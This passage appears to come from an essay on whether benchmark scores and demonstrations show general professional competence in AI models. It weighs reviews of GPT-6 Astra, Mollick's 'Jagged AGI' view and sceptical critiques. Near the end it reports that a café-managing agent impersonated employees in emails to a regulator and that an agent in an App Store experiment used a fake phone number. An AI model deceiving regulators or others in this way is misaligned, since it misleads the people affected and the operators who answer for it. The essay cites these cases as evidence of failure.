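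The relationship may also change over time. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports an estimate that a 10-point rise in measured model intelligence now goes with 20% more developer traffic, compared with nearly 69% in late 2025. One estimate is weak evidence, but such a fall would make sense if older models were already good enough for many purposes.

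### Three views of general competence

Some people who have used the latest models think the models are already close to general competence. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, got early access to GPT-6 Astra and ran over 20 billion tokens through it. Latent Space's reviewers conclude that Astra is a "fully capable" AI engineer. They report that it can choose and train models, label data, fix whole systems, and direct other agents over very long projects. They also report that Greg Brockman of OpenAI says AGI is here.

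The best argument for Astra's professional competence is that it handles whole workflows, which partly answers the complaint about self-contained tasks. Astra was given work that its testers actually wanted done, including building a dozen tools and sorting out personal finances. In the reported cost comparison, a junior engineer costs $200 to $1,000 a day, while Astra did similar work for $100 over two days.

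But the reviewers chose the projects, directed the work and judged the results, and they don't give a failure rate. They describe one of the products, a replacement for two services that programmers use to store and publish code, as functional but incomplete. The price comparison leaves out the time people spent supervising. One reader commented that a fair comparison would use the cost of reliable, completed work, including human review. The review is good evidence that Astra can do much of what a junior AI engineer does under an experienced person's direction. It is weaker evidence about engineers who work without such direction, and very little evidence about nurses or lawyers.

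Mollick takes a position in between. He defines AGI as AI that is "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition, and calls it "Jagged AGI" because it is still well behind people in some important areas. His definition deliberately excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Someone could therefore accept his assessment of Fable and still doubt that it could replace an employee.

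Mollick thinks the remaining gaps no longer come from simple errors and have more to do with taste and judgement. But Fable 5.2 got 6.6% of Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions wrong, which suggests that simple errors haven't disappeared. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers picked questions that trip models up and didn't allow tools, which might have let Fable enlarge a picture or check a count. Such errors may be rare or easy for the model to correct in the kind of project Mollick tried.

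He also points out that people wouldn't meet some of the standards that critics apply to AI. For example, he would also have doubted a person who promised to make him money from a business that needed only 20 minutes of his time a month.

Hua and colleagues take a sceptical view, arguing that current methods of designing and reporting benchmarks don't adequately reflect competence at work. They also argue that a benchmark named after a whole profession may sample only a small part of its work. On this view, a score on legal tasks supports a conclusion about those tasks, but not about lawyers without further evidence.

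Task scores can sometimes support claims about jobs, and they can often count against a claim that an agent can do one. If an agent fails at most of the ordinary tasks in an occupation, and neither the grader nor the tools are to blame, it can't do the job. Evaluators can also directly test some parts of a job that the tasks leave out. CoworkerBench, for example, makes agents work out what a position requires. Each such test makes it a little safer to draw conclusions about the job from task scores.

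The main disagreement is over whether the untested parts of professional work will improve along with the tested ones. If finding context, using judgement and handling people draw on the same general ability as benchmark tasks, high scores suggest that agents have nearly caught up on these as well. If they are separate skills that developers must train one by one, scores could approach 100% while agents still cannot do most jobs. The best evidence so far comes from tests such as Epoch AI's, in which the leading models averaged 65% on its rubrics but produced no deliverable it would have accepted from an employee. This is evidence against the models already having general professional competence, at least at one organisation in autumn 2026, but not against their gaining it soon.

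### The same test for demonstrations

Demonstrations need to support the same four inferences. The inference from the work to a verdict can be very strong, because an expert can spend days on one result. Lattner read Claude's compiler and found design choices that no pass-or-fail test would have picked up. But this inference can be weak when the only judge is the person who ran the demonstration.

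Demonstrations are weakest as evidence about similar tasks, because each has a sample size of one, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. If a model can answer three versions of a simple question perfectly and fail on the fourth, one successful project is weak evidence that a similar-looking one will succeed.

Demonstrations can be better evidence than benchmarks of whether an agent can do a whole job, because they can include the parts that self-contained tasks leave out. The agents that ran Anthropic's shop and the Stockholm café had to find out what customers wanted, deal with suppliers and respond to complaints, without being given the relevant facts. Their mistakes are informative for the same reason. Even an agent that writes emails well has failed at part of a manager's job if it impersonates employees in emails to a regulator, and a benchmark would probably not have included that part.

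One café is a poor basis for conclusions about AI managers in general. It used one model in one scaffold, and people made the sandwiches. A different agent might have dealt honestly with the regulators but made worse mistakes elsewhere.

The most useful part of a demonstration for making decisions is often the record of what went wrong and who had to step in. For example, a company that knew about the fake phone number in the App Store experiment could have someone read every form before the agent sends it, which would take a few minutes per app.
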